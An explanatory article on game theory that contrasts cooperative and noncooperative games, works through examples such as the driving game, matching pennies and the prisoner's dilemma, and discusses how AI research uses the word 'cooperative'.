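# Cooperative and noncooperative games: why agents with shared interests must still form their own strategies

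## What is a game, and how can the players' interests in it differ?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what happens to each participant depends on the others' choices as well as their own. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its first general formulation in 1944, and economists, biologists and computer scientists now use it routinely. Its two main branches are cooperative game theory, which studies games in which the players can make binding agreements, and noncooperative game theory, which studies games in which each player chooses separately. In artificial intelligence research, "cooperative" usually means that the agents share a goal. Two agents who want exactly the same thing but cannot make binding agreements are therefore cooperative in the AI sense, but game theorists would call their game noncooperative because each agent must choose its own strategy.

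### The parts of a game

A situation is a game when at least one participant can do the best for herself only by anticipating what others will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* contrasts kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. The rock's weight and the slope's steepness determine what happens to the rock. But a person will try to guess what the kicker intends and get out of the way or strike first, so the kicker has to allow for that.

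In *Multiagent Systems*, Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) define a game in its simplest form, the normal form, as a finite set of players, each with a set of actions and a payoff function. The players may be people, firms or computer programs. A player's payoff function assigns her a number for every combination of actions the players might take. In one of their examples, the driving game, two drivers head towards each other in a country without traffic rules, and each must keep left or keep right. If they choose the same side, they pass safely and each gets 1; otherwise each gets 0.

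| Driving game | Column: Left | Column: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

By convention one player, Row, picks the row and the other, Column, picks the column. The cell where the two choices meet gives Row's payoff first and Column's second. Neither player sees the other's choice before making their own. Game theorists call such choices simultaneous, even when they are made at different times. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one firm may decide on its marketing campaign months before a rival does, but the choices still count as simultaneous if neither firm knows what the other has decided.

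Payoffs measure how much a player wants each outcome, whether the reasons are generous or selfish. Their scale is arbitrary, like a temperature scale. If u is a player's payoff, then au + b describes the same preferences for any constant b and any positive constant a, so a driver's 1 and 0 could just as well be 100 and 40. Nobody can therefore tell from a matrix whether Row wants a safe passage more than Column does. Shoham and Leyton-Brown compare different players' payoffs to sums of money in different currencies with unknown exchange rates.

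### Strategies, best responses and equilibrium

A strategy is a player's complete plan of action. In the driving game, each driver acts once without seeing the other's choice, so a strategy is just an action. If Column instead sees which side Row has taken before steering, Column still has two actions but now has four strategies: always left, always right, the same side as Row, or the opposite side. According to Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, von Neumann used this idea in 1928 to reduce games with many moves to a single stage in which all players choose their strategies at once.

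A player using a pure strategy chooses one action with certainty, while a player using a mixed strategy chooses among several at random, with fixed probabilities. If Row keeps left with probability p and Column with probability q, they pass safely with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which is also each player's expected payoff. When p and q are both 0.9, this is 0.82. A mixed strategy need not mean that a player literally chooses at random. Shoham and Leyton-Brown mention other interpretations, including that the probabilities express what the other players believe about a definite choice, or that they are the shares of a large population who always make each choice.

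A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given what the others do or what she believes they will do. If Column keeps left with probability q, Row's expected payoff is q from keeping left and 1 − q from keeping right. Her best response is therefore to keep left when q is above one half and right when q is below one half. When q is exactly one half, keeping left, keeping right and any mixture of the two are all best responses.

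A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing alone. The driving game has two equilibria in pure strategies, both left and both right. It also has one in which each driver picks either side with probability one half. If one driver does this, the other's expected payoff is 0.5 on either side, so neither driver gains or loses by switching alone. The concept is named after the mathematician John Nash, whose paper *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) begins from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of two-person zero-sum games. Myerson credits Nash with proposing equilibrium as a general solution concept for games.

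A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose both drivers know that the road is two-way, but Row thinks Column believes it is one-way. Both know the game, but it isn't common knowledge because Row doesn't know that Column knows it, so she will guess wrongly about how he will drive. Game theorists usually assume that the matrix is common knowledge, though each driver still doesn't know what the other will choose.

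### Opposed interests

Whether players are friends or enemies depends on their payoffs, so it can't be determined from a list of the players and their possible actions. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, illustrates this with three versions of a game in which only the payoffs differ. Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty are on separate trains, unable to communicate, and each must decide whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins a prize when they get off at different stations, and Moriarty wins it when they get off at the same one, they are adversaries. If both win a prize for getting off at the same station, whichever it is, they are partners. In the third version, both are rewarded for meeting, but Holmes gets more at one station and Moriarty gets more at another, so they are partners with conflicting preferences about where to meet.

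The adversarial version is a constant-sum game, one in which the players' payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome. The standard small example is matching pennies. Row and Column each lay down a penny, heads or tails up. Row takes both coins if they match and Column takes both if they do not. Here are the payoffs in coins taken from the table:

| Matching pennies, coins taken | Column: Heads | Column: Tails |
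|---|---|---|
| **Row: Heads** | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| **Row: Tails** | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |

Every cell adds up to 2. But each player put a penny in, so it is just as natural to count net winnings, which means subtracting 1 from every payoff:

| Matching pennies, net winnings | Column: Heads | Column: Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row: Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Now every cell adds up to zero, and the game is zero-sum. Nobody has any reason to play it differently. Suppose that Row expects heads from Column with probability 0.7. Counting coins taken, she expects 1.4 from heads and 0.6 from tails, so heads is better by 0.8. Counting net winnings, she expects 0.4 from heads and −0.4 from tails, and heads is again better by 0.8. For any probability q of heads the advantage is 4q − 2 under either way of counting, because the penny that comes off comes off whatever she does.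 The same holds for Column. Best responses therefore stay as they were, and so do the equilibria. (There is only one here, with each player showing heads half the time; in every cell of the matrix either Row or Column would rather have shown the other side.)

This works for any constant total c, not just 2. Subtracting c/2 from each player's payoff in every outcome produces a zero-sum game, and so does subtracting all of c from one player's payoff. Each player's deduction must be the same in every outcome, because a fee that Row paid only when she showed heads would give her a new reason to show tails.

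In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two players' payoffs always total 1. A fugitive must cross a river by one of three bridges while an armed hunter waits at one of them. The fugitive's survival is worth 1 to him and 0 to the hunter, and his death is worth 0 to him and 1 to her. If falling rocks kill one in ten people who use a certain bridge, and he crosses there while she waits elsewhere, his expected payoff is 0.9 and hers is 0.1. The total is still 1, so the element of chance doesn't give them any shared interest.

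Because payoff scales are arbitrary, two players can be completely opposed even if their payoffs don't add up to the same total in every outcome. Doubling Row's payoffs in matching pennies, for example, changes the cells to 2, −1 and −2, 1. The totals are now 1 and −1, but Row and Column are exactly as opposed as before. Theorists call a two-player game strictly competitive when any change of strategies that is better for one player is worse for the other. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou prove in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games* that every such game is an affine transformation of a zero-sum game, meaning that rescaling payoffs and adding constants can turn it into one. They wrote the note because they knew of no proof, although others, including the economist Robert Aumann, had asserted the result.

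With more than two players, "zero-sum" no longer has this meaning. If we add a bystander to the driving game who has no choice to make, and whose payoff is −2 when the drivers pass safely and 0 when they do not, the three payoffs add up to zero in every outcome, but the drivers' interests are still identical. Shoham and Leyton-Brown observe that adding such a dummy player can turn any game into a zero-sum one, so we can't infer anything about conflict from the label unless there are exactly two players.

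### Shared and mixed interests

In a common-payoff game, the opposite extreme from pure conflict, all players receive the same payoff in every outcome. The driving game is an example. AI texts tend to call these games fully cooperative.

Identical payoffs require more than ranking the outcomes in the same order because, as Schelling notes, players with the same ranking can still disagree about which risks to take. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 4 and 10 to Row and 0, 6 and 10 to Column. Both players rank them alike. But if they were offered a coin toss between the worst and best outcomes in place of the middle one, Row would accept and Column would refuse, since the toss is worth 5 to each of them. The players have fully shared interests only if they also rank gambles alike, which requires one player's payoffs to be a positive rescaling of the other's. A change of units then makes the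 payoffs equal, just as it can turn a strictly competitive game into a zero-sum one.

Common-payoff games are easy to confuse with coordination games, partly because some writers equate the two. Shoham and Leyton-Brown use "pure coordination game" as another name for a common-payoff game, and Schelling reserves "coordination game" for games in which the players' interests coincide perfectly. A broader definition is more useful, in which a coordination game has several equilibria and the players gain by settling on the same one. This definition includes both the driving game and battle of the sexes. In battle of the sexes, a wife (Row) and a husband (Column) want to see a film together, but she prefers the action film and he prefers the romance.

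| Battle of the sexes | Column: Action | Column: Romance |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Action** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: Romance** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both going to the action film is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the romance. In a third equilibrium, each goes to their own favorite with probability 2/3. They then miss each other five times out of nine, and each expects a payoff of only 2/3, less than either would get if they always saw the other's favorite together. So the couple have much to gain from coordinating, even though their payoffs differ and they disagree about where to go. Conversely, some common-payoff games pose no coordination problem. If two workers share a bonus, and each one's care adds 1 to both payoffs whatever the other does, the only equilibrium is for both to take care.

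Battle of the sexes is also a mixed-motive game, Schelling's term for one in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. He pictures each outcome as a point on a graph, with one player's payoff along each axis. The points lie on a falling line in a game of pure conflict and on a rising line in a game of pure common interest. In a mixed-motive game, a falling line joins at least one pair of points and a rising line joins at least one other pair. For the couple, switching from separate cinemas to seeing either film together benefits both, while switching from the action film to the romance makes him better off and her worse off.

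The most famous mixed-motive game is the prisoner's dilemma. Its name comes from a story about two suspects under separate interrogation, but Shoham and Leyton-Brown introduce it through two people sharing a computer network. Each can run software that slows down when the network is congested (Cooperate) or software that does not (Defect). If both cooperate, their data arrive with a delay of 1 millisecond; if both defect, the delay is 3. If only one defects, the defector has no delay and the other has 4. Taking the delays as negative payoffs and adding 4 to each, which as before alters nobody's choices, gives this matrix:

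| Prisoner's dilemma | Column: Cooperate | Column: Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row: Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting is the best response to either action, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. The only equilibrium is therefore for both players to defect, although both would prefer that both cooperate. Because the game has only one equilibrium, it is not a coordination game.

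How much the players agree varies widely among mixed-motive games. The four outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma form six pairs, and both players prefer the same outcome in only one of them, mutual cooperation against mutual defection. Battle of the sexes has three distinct payoff points, and the players agree on two of the three pairs. Payoff correlation, a measure discussed later, puts these comparisons on a single scale. The degree of agreement doesn't depend on whether the players can sign an enforceable contract. "Cooperate" in the prisoner's dilemma is the name of an action, and two network users with those payoffs may or may not be able to bind themselves to it.

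## What does "cooperative" mean in game theory, and what does it mean in AI?

The game-theory sense of "cooperative" is older than the AI sense, but game theorists took about twenty years to settle on binding agreements as the test of whether a game is cooperative.

### From coalitions to enforceable agreements

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book contains a theory of two-person zero-sum games, in which the players have nothing to agree about, and a theory of larger games that centers on coalitions, groups of players who act together. They did not divide games into cooperative and noncooperative ones. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the edited record of a Nobel seminar, reports that half of the 1944 book concerns coalitions, binding agreements and side payments, which players make to one another to share their gains.

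Nash distinguished cooperative from noncooperative games in 1951. He called von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of larger games cooperative and based his own on the absence of coalitions. In a noncooperative game, he wrote, each participant acts "without collaboration or communication with any of the others". A cooperative game, by his definition, has the usual players, strategies and payoffs, but the players may communicate and form coalitions, which an umpire enforces. He expected his own theory to suit games in which the accepted ethics of fair play rule out collaboration, and named poker as the most obvious example. Three poker players could profit by colluding against a fourth, so the game is noncooperative only as long as they respect those ethics.

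Some games fit neither of Nash's two definitions. Suppose the drivers in the driving game can speak by radio before they meet, but no court or umpire will hold them to what they say. Their game isn't noncooperative in Nash's sense, because they communicate, but it isn't cooperative either, because nobody enforces their coalition.

The economist John Harsanyi (1966) closed the gap by making enforcement the only test. In *A General Theory of Rational Behavior in Game Situations*, he sought a theory that gives every player a definite payoff in every class of game, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory had not done for two-person games with a variable total or for games with more players. As he restated his definition at the 1994 Nobel seminar, a game is cooperative if the players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats, and so fully commit themselves to particular strategies,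 and noncooperative if they cannot. He considered Nash's ban on communication needlessly restrictive, because talking does not really help players reach a cooperative outcome if they cannot enforce an agreement. This is plausible for the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player still does best by defecting, whatever the two have promised, but it is too sweeping for the drivers, who can coordinate by agreeing on the left.

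Later definitions tend to follow Harsanyi's. In Holzman's *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games*, for instance, players may communicate and discuss joint plans before play begins, but each then decides alone and follows a plan only if doing so is rational for her. The drivers with radios are therefore playing a noncooperative game, even though they talk first.

### What each theory takes as given and what it predicts

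According to the scientific background to the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics, noncooperative theory starts with the players' strategy sets and their preferences over the resulting outcomes, while cooperative theory starts with the binding agreements players could make and their preferences over those agreements. Noncooperative theory predicts an equilibrium, and Nash proved that every finite game has at least one if players may use mixed strategies.

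In *Teams of Selfish Agents*, a chapter of *Multiagent Systems*, Shoham and Leyton-Brown explain that cooperative game theory models what each player wants, but replaces individual actions with a coarser description of what groups can achieve. In the simplest version, a function v gives each coalition S a value v(S), the total payoff that its members can secure and divide among themselves as they like. Theorists call this a coalitional game and use it to predict how the players will divide the payoff, or sometimes to recommend how they should.

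Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal have $300 to divide, and any two of them can sign a binding agreement that imposes a division on all three. Nobody can secure anything alone, so v is 0 for each person, while it is 300 for each pair and for all three together. The total never changes, so whatever one person gains, the other two lose between them. But who gets the money depends on which two people agree.

If the three split the money equally, Ann and Ben can do better by leaving Cal out and taking $150 each. Before they sign, Cal can offer Ben $170 and keep $130. Ann, who would now get nothing, can offer Cal $150 and keep $150, which leaves Ben out. The haggling has no natural end, because some pair can always improve on the current division. Let a, b and c be the three shares. If no pair can improve on a division, then a + b, a + c and b + c must each be at least 300. Adding these up gives 2(a + b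 + c) ≥ 900, so the shares would have to total at least $450, but there is only $300. The core, the set of divisions on which no coalition can improve, is therefore empty.

Other solution concepts do give an answer for this game, though not all give the same one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed the stable set. One stable set for this game consists of the three divisions in which two people take $150 each and the third gets nothing. Moving from one of these divisions to another never benefits two people, so no pair would choose it. In any other division, at least two people get less than $150, and any two of them would gain by agreeing to take $150 each. This stable set therefore predicts that two people will split the money equally, but not which two.

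The Shapley value gives each player her average contribution if the players join the coalition one by one in random order. Here the second person to join adds $300 and the others add nothing. Each person comes second in a third of the possible orders, so each gets $100. The nucleolus also gives everyone $100. A coalition's complaint is what it could secure minus what its members receive, and the nucleolus is the division that makes the largest complaint as small as possible. With equal shares, each pair receives $200 and has a complaint of $100. Any other division leaves some pair with less than $200 and so a larger complaint.

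The $100 and the $150 can be reconciled. If every pair is equally likely to form, each person has a two-thirds chance of getting $150, which is worth $100 on average. So the Shapley value can describe Ann's prospects before the haggling starts, and the stable set can describe how it ends. Still, a theory with several solution concepts leaves its users to choose which one to apply. At the Nobel seminar, Harsanyi complained that stable sets had very few empirical applications and suggested that a solution with sharper predictions would be preferable. Kuhn added that some games have no stable set.

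For two players, Nash had found a more precise solution while he was still an undergraduate. He required that rescaling a player's payoffs not affect the outcome, that no other feasible outcome be better for one player without being worse for the other, that removing alternatives the players would not have chosen change nothing, and that players in symmetric positions get the same payoff. The only outcome that meets all four requirements is the one that maximizes the product of the players' gains over what each would get without an agreement. Suppose Row and Column can share $90 if they agree and get nothing otherwise. If each player's payoff is the number of dollars received, the solution is $45 each. If Column is wary of risk and his payoff is instead the square root of his dollars, the solution maximizes x√(90 − x), where x is Row's share. This gives Row $60 and Column $30. The calculation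 depends on the players' preferences and the agreements open to them, but not on who makes an offer or when.

Nash also proposed connecting the two theories by writing out the negotiation as moves in a larger noncooperative game and solving that game, rather than assuming that players will reach a bargain. Game theorists call this the Nash program. Applying it to the $300 requires details that v leaves out. Suppose that Ann may propose one division in whole dollars, that it takes effect if either Ben or Cal accepts, and that everyone gets $100 if both refuse. Ann can offer Ben $101 and Cal nothing. Ben does better to accept, since he would get only $100 if the proposal failed, and Ann keeps $199. If Ben made the proposal instead, he could get the $199.

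Harsanyi said at the seminar that Nash's papers at first encouraged theorists to develop the two theories almost as separate disciplines and to concentrate on cooperative solutions. Between about 1970 and 1980, theorists turned to noncooperative games, including noncooperative models of bargaining, partly because of the Nash program. The introduction to *Cooperation*, a survey of game theory's contributions to the subject, describes the two approaches as different ways of looking at the same problem. The cooperative approach has an advantage when nobody knows the bargaining procedure in detail, but it can't explain why agreements hold, because it assumes that they do.

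### How AI researchers use the word

AI textbooks classify settings by how closely the agents' interests align. In Poole and Mackworth's *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, a setting is fully cooperative when the agents share the same utility function, which is another name for a payoff function. It is fully competitive when one agent can win only if another loses. Most interactions fall in between. For example, two neighboring store owners may both want a clean and inviting street while competing for the same customers. This classification doesn't depend on whether the agents can make agreements, so two robots with the same utility function are in a fully cooperative setting even if they cannot communicate.

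The usage was still current in 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit of its online curriculum, defines fully cooperative settings as those in which all agents share objectives. In one exercise, students rank several situations from most cooperative to most competitive. The situations include robots moving stock around a warehouse, people fishing in the same lake to feed their families, and two friends who want to meet in town but cannot communicate and prefer slightly different places. The friends face much the same problem as the couple in battle of the sexes. A game theorist would also want to know whether the people at the lake can enforce a limit on each other's catch, but the ranking doesn't depend on it.

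Cooperative AI research mostly studies settings that are not fully cooperative. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), who proposed the field's scope in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, define it as AI research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They treat pure common interest as an edge case, which arises, for example, if developers succeed in giving a machine the goals its user intends. They think the problems are harder when the preferences of several parties all count, because these parties have to bargain and may not trust each other.

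Dafoe and colleagues were also reacting to their own discipline's preference for chess, Go and two-player poker. They counted citations to multi-agent research, using keywords as a rough proxy for a paper's subject. In machine learning papers, between 10 and 15 percent of these citations were to research on purely conflicting interests, compared with 2 percent in economics. They thought this focus left mixed-motive and common-interest settings underexplored. The Cooperative AI Foundation prioritizes mixed-motive settings, partly because most real interactions are of this kind. It also expects companies to have commercial reasons to make agents with shared goals work well together.

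"Cooperative" in the field's name therefore describes the behavior researchers hope to produce, while "fully cooperative" describes the payoffs the agents start with. Cooperation is not always desirable, however. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) note in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that people generally want firms to compete on price, so cooperation between their pricing algorithms would be a problem.

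Conitzer and Oesterheld also note that their approach to cooperative AI, confusingly, relies mainly on noncooperative game theory. This is because cooperative game theory assumes some mechanism for enforcing agreements, whereas they want to know how agents can reach good outcomes without one being given. Their example of the traveler's dilemma shows that even agents with nearly identical interests may fail to do so. One remedy they discuss is letting programs read each other's code. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. If both submit this program, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by changing alone. The players have committed themselves by choosing a program, and that choice is an ordinary strategy in a larger noncooperative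 game. But the equilibrium is fragile, because a program that differs by a single character is no longer a copy.

Some texts use both senses of "cooperative" side by side. In the bibliographic notes in the 2023 edition of their textbook, Poole and Mackworth write that the chapter covered only noncooperative games and left out cooperative ones, in which agents can communicate and negotiate. A few lines later, they call Hanabi a cooperative card game. In Hanabi, the players share a single score, and each sees everyone's cards except her own. The game is fully cooperative in the AI sense, but it is noncooperative in game theory because players can give hints but cannot make binding agreements about how to play. Poole and Mackworth also mention Diplomacy, a board game that requires negotiation. Players can make promises, but the rules don't enforce them, so Diplomacy is also noncooperative by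 Harsanyi's test.

In the chapter *Introduction to Noncooperative Game Theory*, Shoham and Leyton-Brown warn that the name could wrongly suggest that the theory applies only when interests conflict. Cooperative theory also isn't limited to cases where interests agree. In their chapter on cooperative theory, which they prefer to call coalitional, they add that "cooperative" does not mean that each agent is agreeable and will follow arbitrary instructions. Yet that chapter opens by recalling the book's earlier discussion of "teams of cooperative agents", who are agreeable in this way.

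### Interests and enforcement together

A game can be cooperative in either sense but not the other, because the AI sense concerns interests and the game-theoretic sense concerns enforcement. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Agreements bind: cooperative in game theory | Agreements do not bind: noncooperative in game theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Common interests: fully cooperative in the AI sense** | Two drivers sign an enforceable agreement about which side to take | The driving game |
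| **Opposed interests: fully competitive in the AI sense** | Three people divide $300 by majority | Matching pennies |

In the driving game without enforcement, each driver chooses a side by guessing what the other will do. If they can sign an enforceable agreement, we can describe their situation by what each can secure alone and what they can secure together. A driver who keeps left with probability p can guarantee herself an expected payoff of only the smaller of p and 1 − p, since the other might always take the side she is less likely to choose, so the most she can guarantee is one half. Together they can secure a payoff of 1 each. Neither has to give anything up for this, so they have nothing to divide. Cooperative theory predicts that they will pass safely but not which side they will choose, because both agreements give the same payoffs.

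In matching pennies, the players have opposed interests and no way to enforce an agreement. Enforcement would not help them, because each can expect to break even without an agreement. Any agreement that gave Row more than that on average would give Column less, so Column would refuse it.

With a third player, binding agreements can matter even though the total is fixed. By making one, Ann and Ben can each move from $100 to $150 at Cal's expense. "Opposed" has a looser meaning in this cell, because three people can't have completely opposed interests pair by pair. If Ann's gain always meant a loss for both Ben and Cal, then Ben and Cal would have an interest in common. Dafoe and colleagues also observe that purely conflicting interests are almost entirely confined to two-player games, since adding a third player typically lets at least one pair cooperate against the other player.

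Mixed-motive games fall between the two rows of the table, and they can also be played with or without enforcement. Battle of the sexes is noncooperative if the couple choose their cinemas separately, and cooperative if they can first sign a contract about which film to see.

### "Cooperate" as the name of a move

"Cooperate" is also the usual name for one of the two actions in the prisoner's dilemma. Kuhn told the Nobel seminar that the mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the game's story in the spring of 1950, while he was on leave at Stanford and had an office in the psychology department. A psychologist asked him to give a seminar on his work, and he used the story to illustrate game theory and Nash equilibrium, including equilibria that are bad for everyone.

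The names of the moves don't affect the analysis. If we called them A and B instead of Cooperate and Defect, each player's best response would still be B. Choosing Cooperate does not make the game cooperative in the game theory sense, because the players still have no binding agreement. It also does not make the game fully cooperative in the AI sense, because the players' payoffs differ when only one of them defects.

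Players may nevertheless both choose Cooperate in a noncooperative game if they meet repeatedly. In an early experiment, two people played 100 rounds, and the experimenters took the results as evidence against the equilibrium of the single game. According to the seminar's record, Nash objected that the rounds were not independent. He argued that if each player's strategy is to cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever, the two strategies are nearly in equilibrium over 100 rounds and exactly in equilibrium over infinitely many.

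The infinite case also requires that the players care enough about the future, as Conitzer and Oesterheld note. Suppose each player values a payoff in the next round at a fraction γ of the same payoff now. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − γ). Defecting now brings 4 in this round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + γ/(1 − γ). When γ is at least one third, cooperating is worth at least as much as defecting, so neither player gains by being the first to defect, and no umpire has to enforce cooperation. Both players defecting in every round is also still an equilibrium.

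## If two players want exactly the same thing, why must each still choose a strategy?

Two drivers trying to pass each other safely get the same payoff in every outcome, so neither can profit at the other's expense. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does. The drivers may still fail to pass safely, because their shared payoff depends on both drivers' choices, and each driver controls only one.

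### Half of an outcome

Row and Column agree on how good each of the four pairs of choices is, but Row can pick only a row, not a pair, and each row contains one good outcome and one bad one.

To compare the rows, she needs a belief about what Column will do. Her best response is still to take the side she thinks he is more likely to take. Her choice depends only on her preference for passing safely and on p, the probability she gives to his keeping left, which is not in the matrix.

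In Shoham and Leyton-Brown's general account, an agent acting alone has an optimal strategy, the one with the highest expected payoff, even in a very uncertain environment. Once the environment includes other agents who are also trying to maximize their payoffs, no strategy is optimal in its own right, because the best one depends on what the others choose.

Column has the same problem with Row, and their beliefs about each other can both be true only in the game's three equilibria. If Row's p is above one half, she keeps left for certain. If Column expects this, he keeps left too, so the only true belief above one half is 1. By the same reasoning, the only true belief below one half is 0. In the third equilibrium, each driver keeps left with probability one half, but a small change in belief would upset it. If Row came to think that Column would keep left with probability 0.51, she would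 keep left every time.

Assuming that both drivers are rational doesn't narrow down which side they will choose. Suppose Row keeps left because she expects Column to keep left, while Column keeps right because he expects Row to keep right. Each is choosing a best response to a belief they can defend. Row can suppose that Column will keep left because he expects her to, and Column can reason the same way about the right. Theorists call a strategy rationalizable if it is a best response to beliefs that take into account the other players' rationality, their knowledge of one's own rationality, and so on without end. Both sides of the road are rationalizable for both drivers, so they can still collide even if they are rational, want the same thing, and know this about each other.

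Caring more about the result wouldn't help them either. If a safe passage were worth a million instead of 1, Row would still switch sides at p = ½. Kindness wouldn't help, because if each driver added k times the other's payoff to their own, the 1s would become 1 + k and the 0s would remain 0, which only changes the scale. A small example that Nash labeled "unsolvable" in his 1951 paper pays both players 1 if they match and −10 if they do not. This is the driving game with every payoff multiplied by 11 and then reduced by 10, so it has the same three equilibria.

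### Why pure conflict can require less knowledge

Row can play matching pennies without guessing what Column will do, although the game might seem harder than the driving game because each player is trying to outguess the other. If she shows heads half the time, she wins half the time whether Column shows heads, tails or any mixture of the two, so her expected net winnings are zero.

This is her maximin strategy, which maximizes her worst-case expected payoff. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, v, such that Row can guarantee herself an expected payoff of at least v and Column can keep her from getting more. Every equilibrium gives her exactly v, so playing safe guarantees her as much as she would get in equilibrium. In matching pennies, v is zero.

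Schelling remarks that a maximin strategy reduces a zero-sum game to "a completely unilateral affair", since a player using it doesn't need to know who her opponent is, or even whether she has one. He adds that in chess it makes no difference whether the pieces look like horses or hamburger buns, or whether the players share a language. If such details did favor one player, the other would have a reason to destroy their influence, by randomizing if necessary.

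Knowing about an opponent can still help. If Row learns that Column favors heads, she can show heads every time and expect to come out ahead. But she needs this knowledge only to get more than the value of the game, and Column can prevent that by playing heads and tails with equal probability.

A driver can also play safe by tossing a fair coin to choose her side. This gives her a one-half chance of passing safely whatever Column does, which is the most she can guarantee herself. In either pure equilibrium she would pass safely every time, but to do that well she has to know or correctly guess which side Column will take. Playing safe therefore halves her chance of a safe passage compared with a pure equilibrium, whereas a player who plays safe in matching pennies can expect to do as well as she would in equilibrium.

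When Nash called his example unsolvable, he meant that its equilibria are not interchangeable. Equilibria are interchangeable if replacing one player's strategy in any equilibrium with that player's strategy from any other always gives an equilibrium. For two players, this means that if (s, t) and (s′, t′) are equilibria, then (s, t′) and (s′, t) are too. Nash noted that every two-player zero-sum game is solvable in this sense.

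For example, suppose that either player in matching pennies may also pass, which calls off the round and gives both of them 0. The players are in equilibrium if both toss their coins fairly, if both pass, or if Row tosses fairly and Column passes. In the last case, Row gets 0 whatever she does because Column has called off the round, and he gets 0 whatever he does because her coin is fair. Row can therefore choose between tossing and passing without wondering which equilibrium Column has in mind.

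To prove this in general, let u(s, t) be Row's payoff, which Column wants to minimize. Since t is Column's best response to s, u(s, t) ≤ u(s, t′). Since s′ is Row's best response to t′, u(s, t′) ≤ u(s′, t′). The same argument starting from the other equilibrium gives u(s′, t′) ≤ u(s′, t) ≤ u(s, t), so all four payoffs are equal. Nobody gains by leaving (s, t′), because Row can't get more than u(s′, t′) against t′, and Column can't reduce her payoff below u(s, t) when she plays s. The same goes for (s′, t).

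The first step of the proof relies on the players having opposed interests. Column's best response then gives Row as little as possible, so any other strategy of his gives her at least as much. In the driving game, Column's best response gives Row as much as possible, so the inequality is reversed. Both drivers choosing left is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing right, but if Row plays her strategy from one and Column plays his from the other, both get 0. The drivers therefore have to choose strategies from the same equilibrium.

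In zero-sum games, interchangeability is guaranteed only when there are two players. Adding a bystander whose losses offset the drivers' gains makes the driving game zero-sum, but the drivers can still make mismatched choices.

A game can also have several equilibria without posing a coordination problem. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis gives a common-payoff game in which Row's first action yields 1 and her second yields 0, whatever Column does. Row's first action forms an equilibrium with either of Column's two actions, so the players reach an equilibrium even if they aim for different ones. Lewis therefore reserves the term "coordination problem" for games in which the players' interests largely coincide and at least two equilibria are "proper", meaning that each player would do strictly worse by changing alone. With two players, proper equilibria are never interchangeable,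 because each player's strategy is the only best response to the other's.

### Matching and differing without a shared cue

Suppose that Row and Column each see the same m identical-looking boxes on a screen, but a computer has shuffled the two screens separately. Each picks a box, and both win if they pick the same one. Whichever box Row picks is equally likely to be anywhere on Column's screen, so they win with probability 1/m, or one time in ten with ten boxes. No strategy can improve on this. Always picking the box in the top left corner doesn't help, for example, because the probability that both corners hold the same box is also 1/m.

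The same figure also follows from Nash's proof that every finite game has an equilibrium that respects all of the game's symmetries. In a matching game with m options, relabeling the options in the same way for both players leaves the payoffs unchanged. A strategy that respects this symmetry must give every option the same probability, 1/m. The chance that both players choose a particular option is then 1/m², so across all m options they match with probability 1/m.

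In one of Lewis's examples, two people want to meet, can each go to any of three places, and do not mind which. In three of the game's equilibria, both go to the same particular place. In three more, both randomize equally between the same two places and meet half the time. In the last and worst, both randomize equally among all three and meet only a third of the time. A theory of rational choice that used only the payoffs and treated identical options identically would select this worst equilibrium. Two real people might well do better, because the places have names, histories and locations that make some of them stand out.

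In some games, players with a common goal have to choose differently. Lewis imagines two people whose telephone call is cut off. Both want to reconnect, which happens only if one calls while the other waits. Suppose they use the same strategy and choose independently, each calling with probability p. The first person calls and the second waits with probability p(1 − p), and the reverse is equally likely, so they succeed with probability 2p(1 − p). This equals ½ − 2(p − ½)², which is never more than one half and reaches one half only when p is one half. If both always call (p = 1) or both always wait (p = 0), they are sure to fail.

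Similarity therefore has opposite effects in the two games. Two drivers who each keep left with probability p choose the same side with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never less than one half. Two callers who each choose one action with probability p succeed only if their choices differ, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p) and so never more than half the time.

The callers have one advantage in that they can try again. If each calls with probability one half on each attempt, they have a 75 percent chance of getting through within two attempts and an 87.5 percent chance within three. Larger groups find it harder to choose different actions. Lewis also describes campers looking for firewood, who waste effort if two search in the same direction. If three campers have three directions to cover and each picks one at random, all three go different ways in only 6 of the 27 equally likely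 combinations, or about 22 percent of the time. No other strategy that all three use independently does better.

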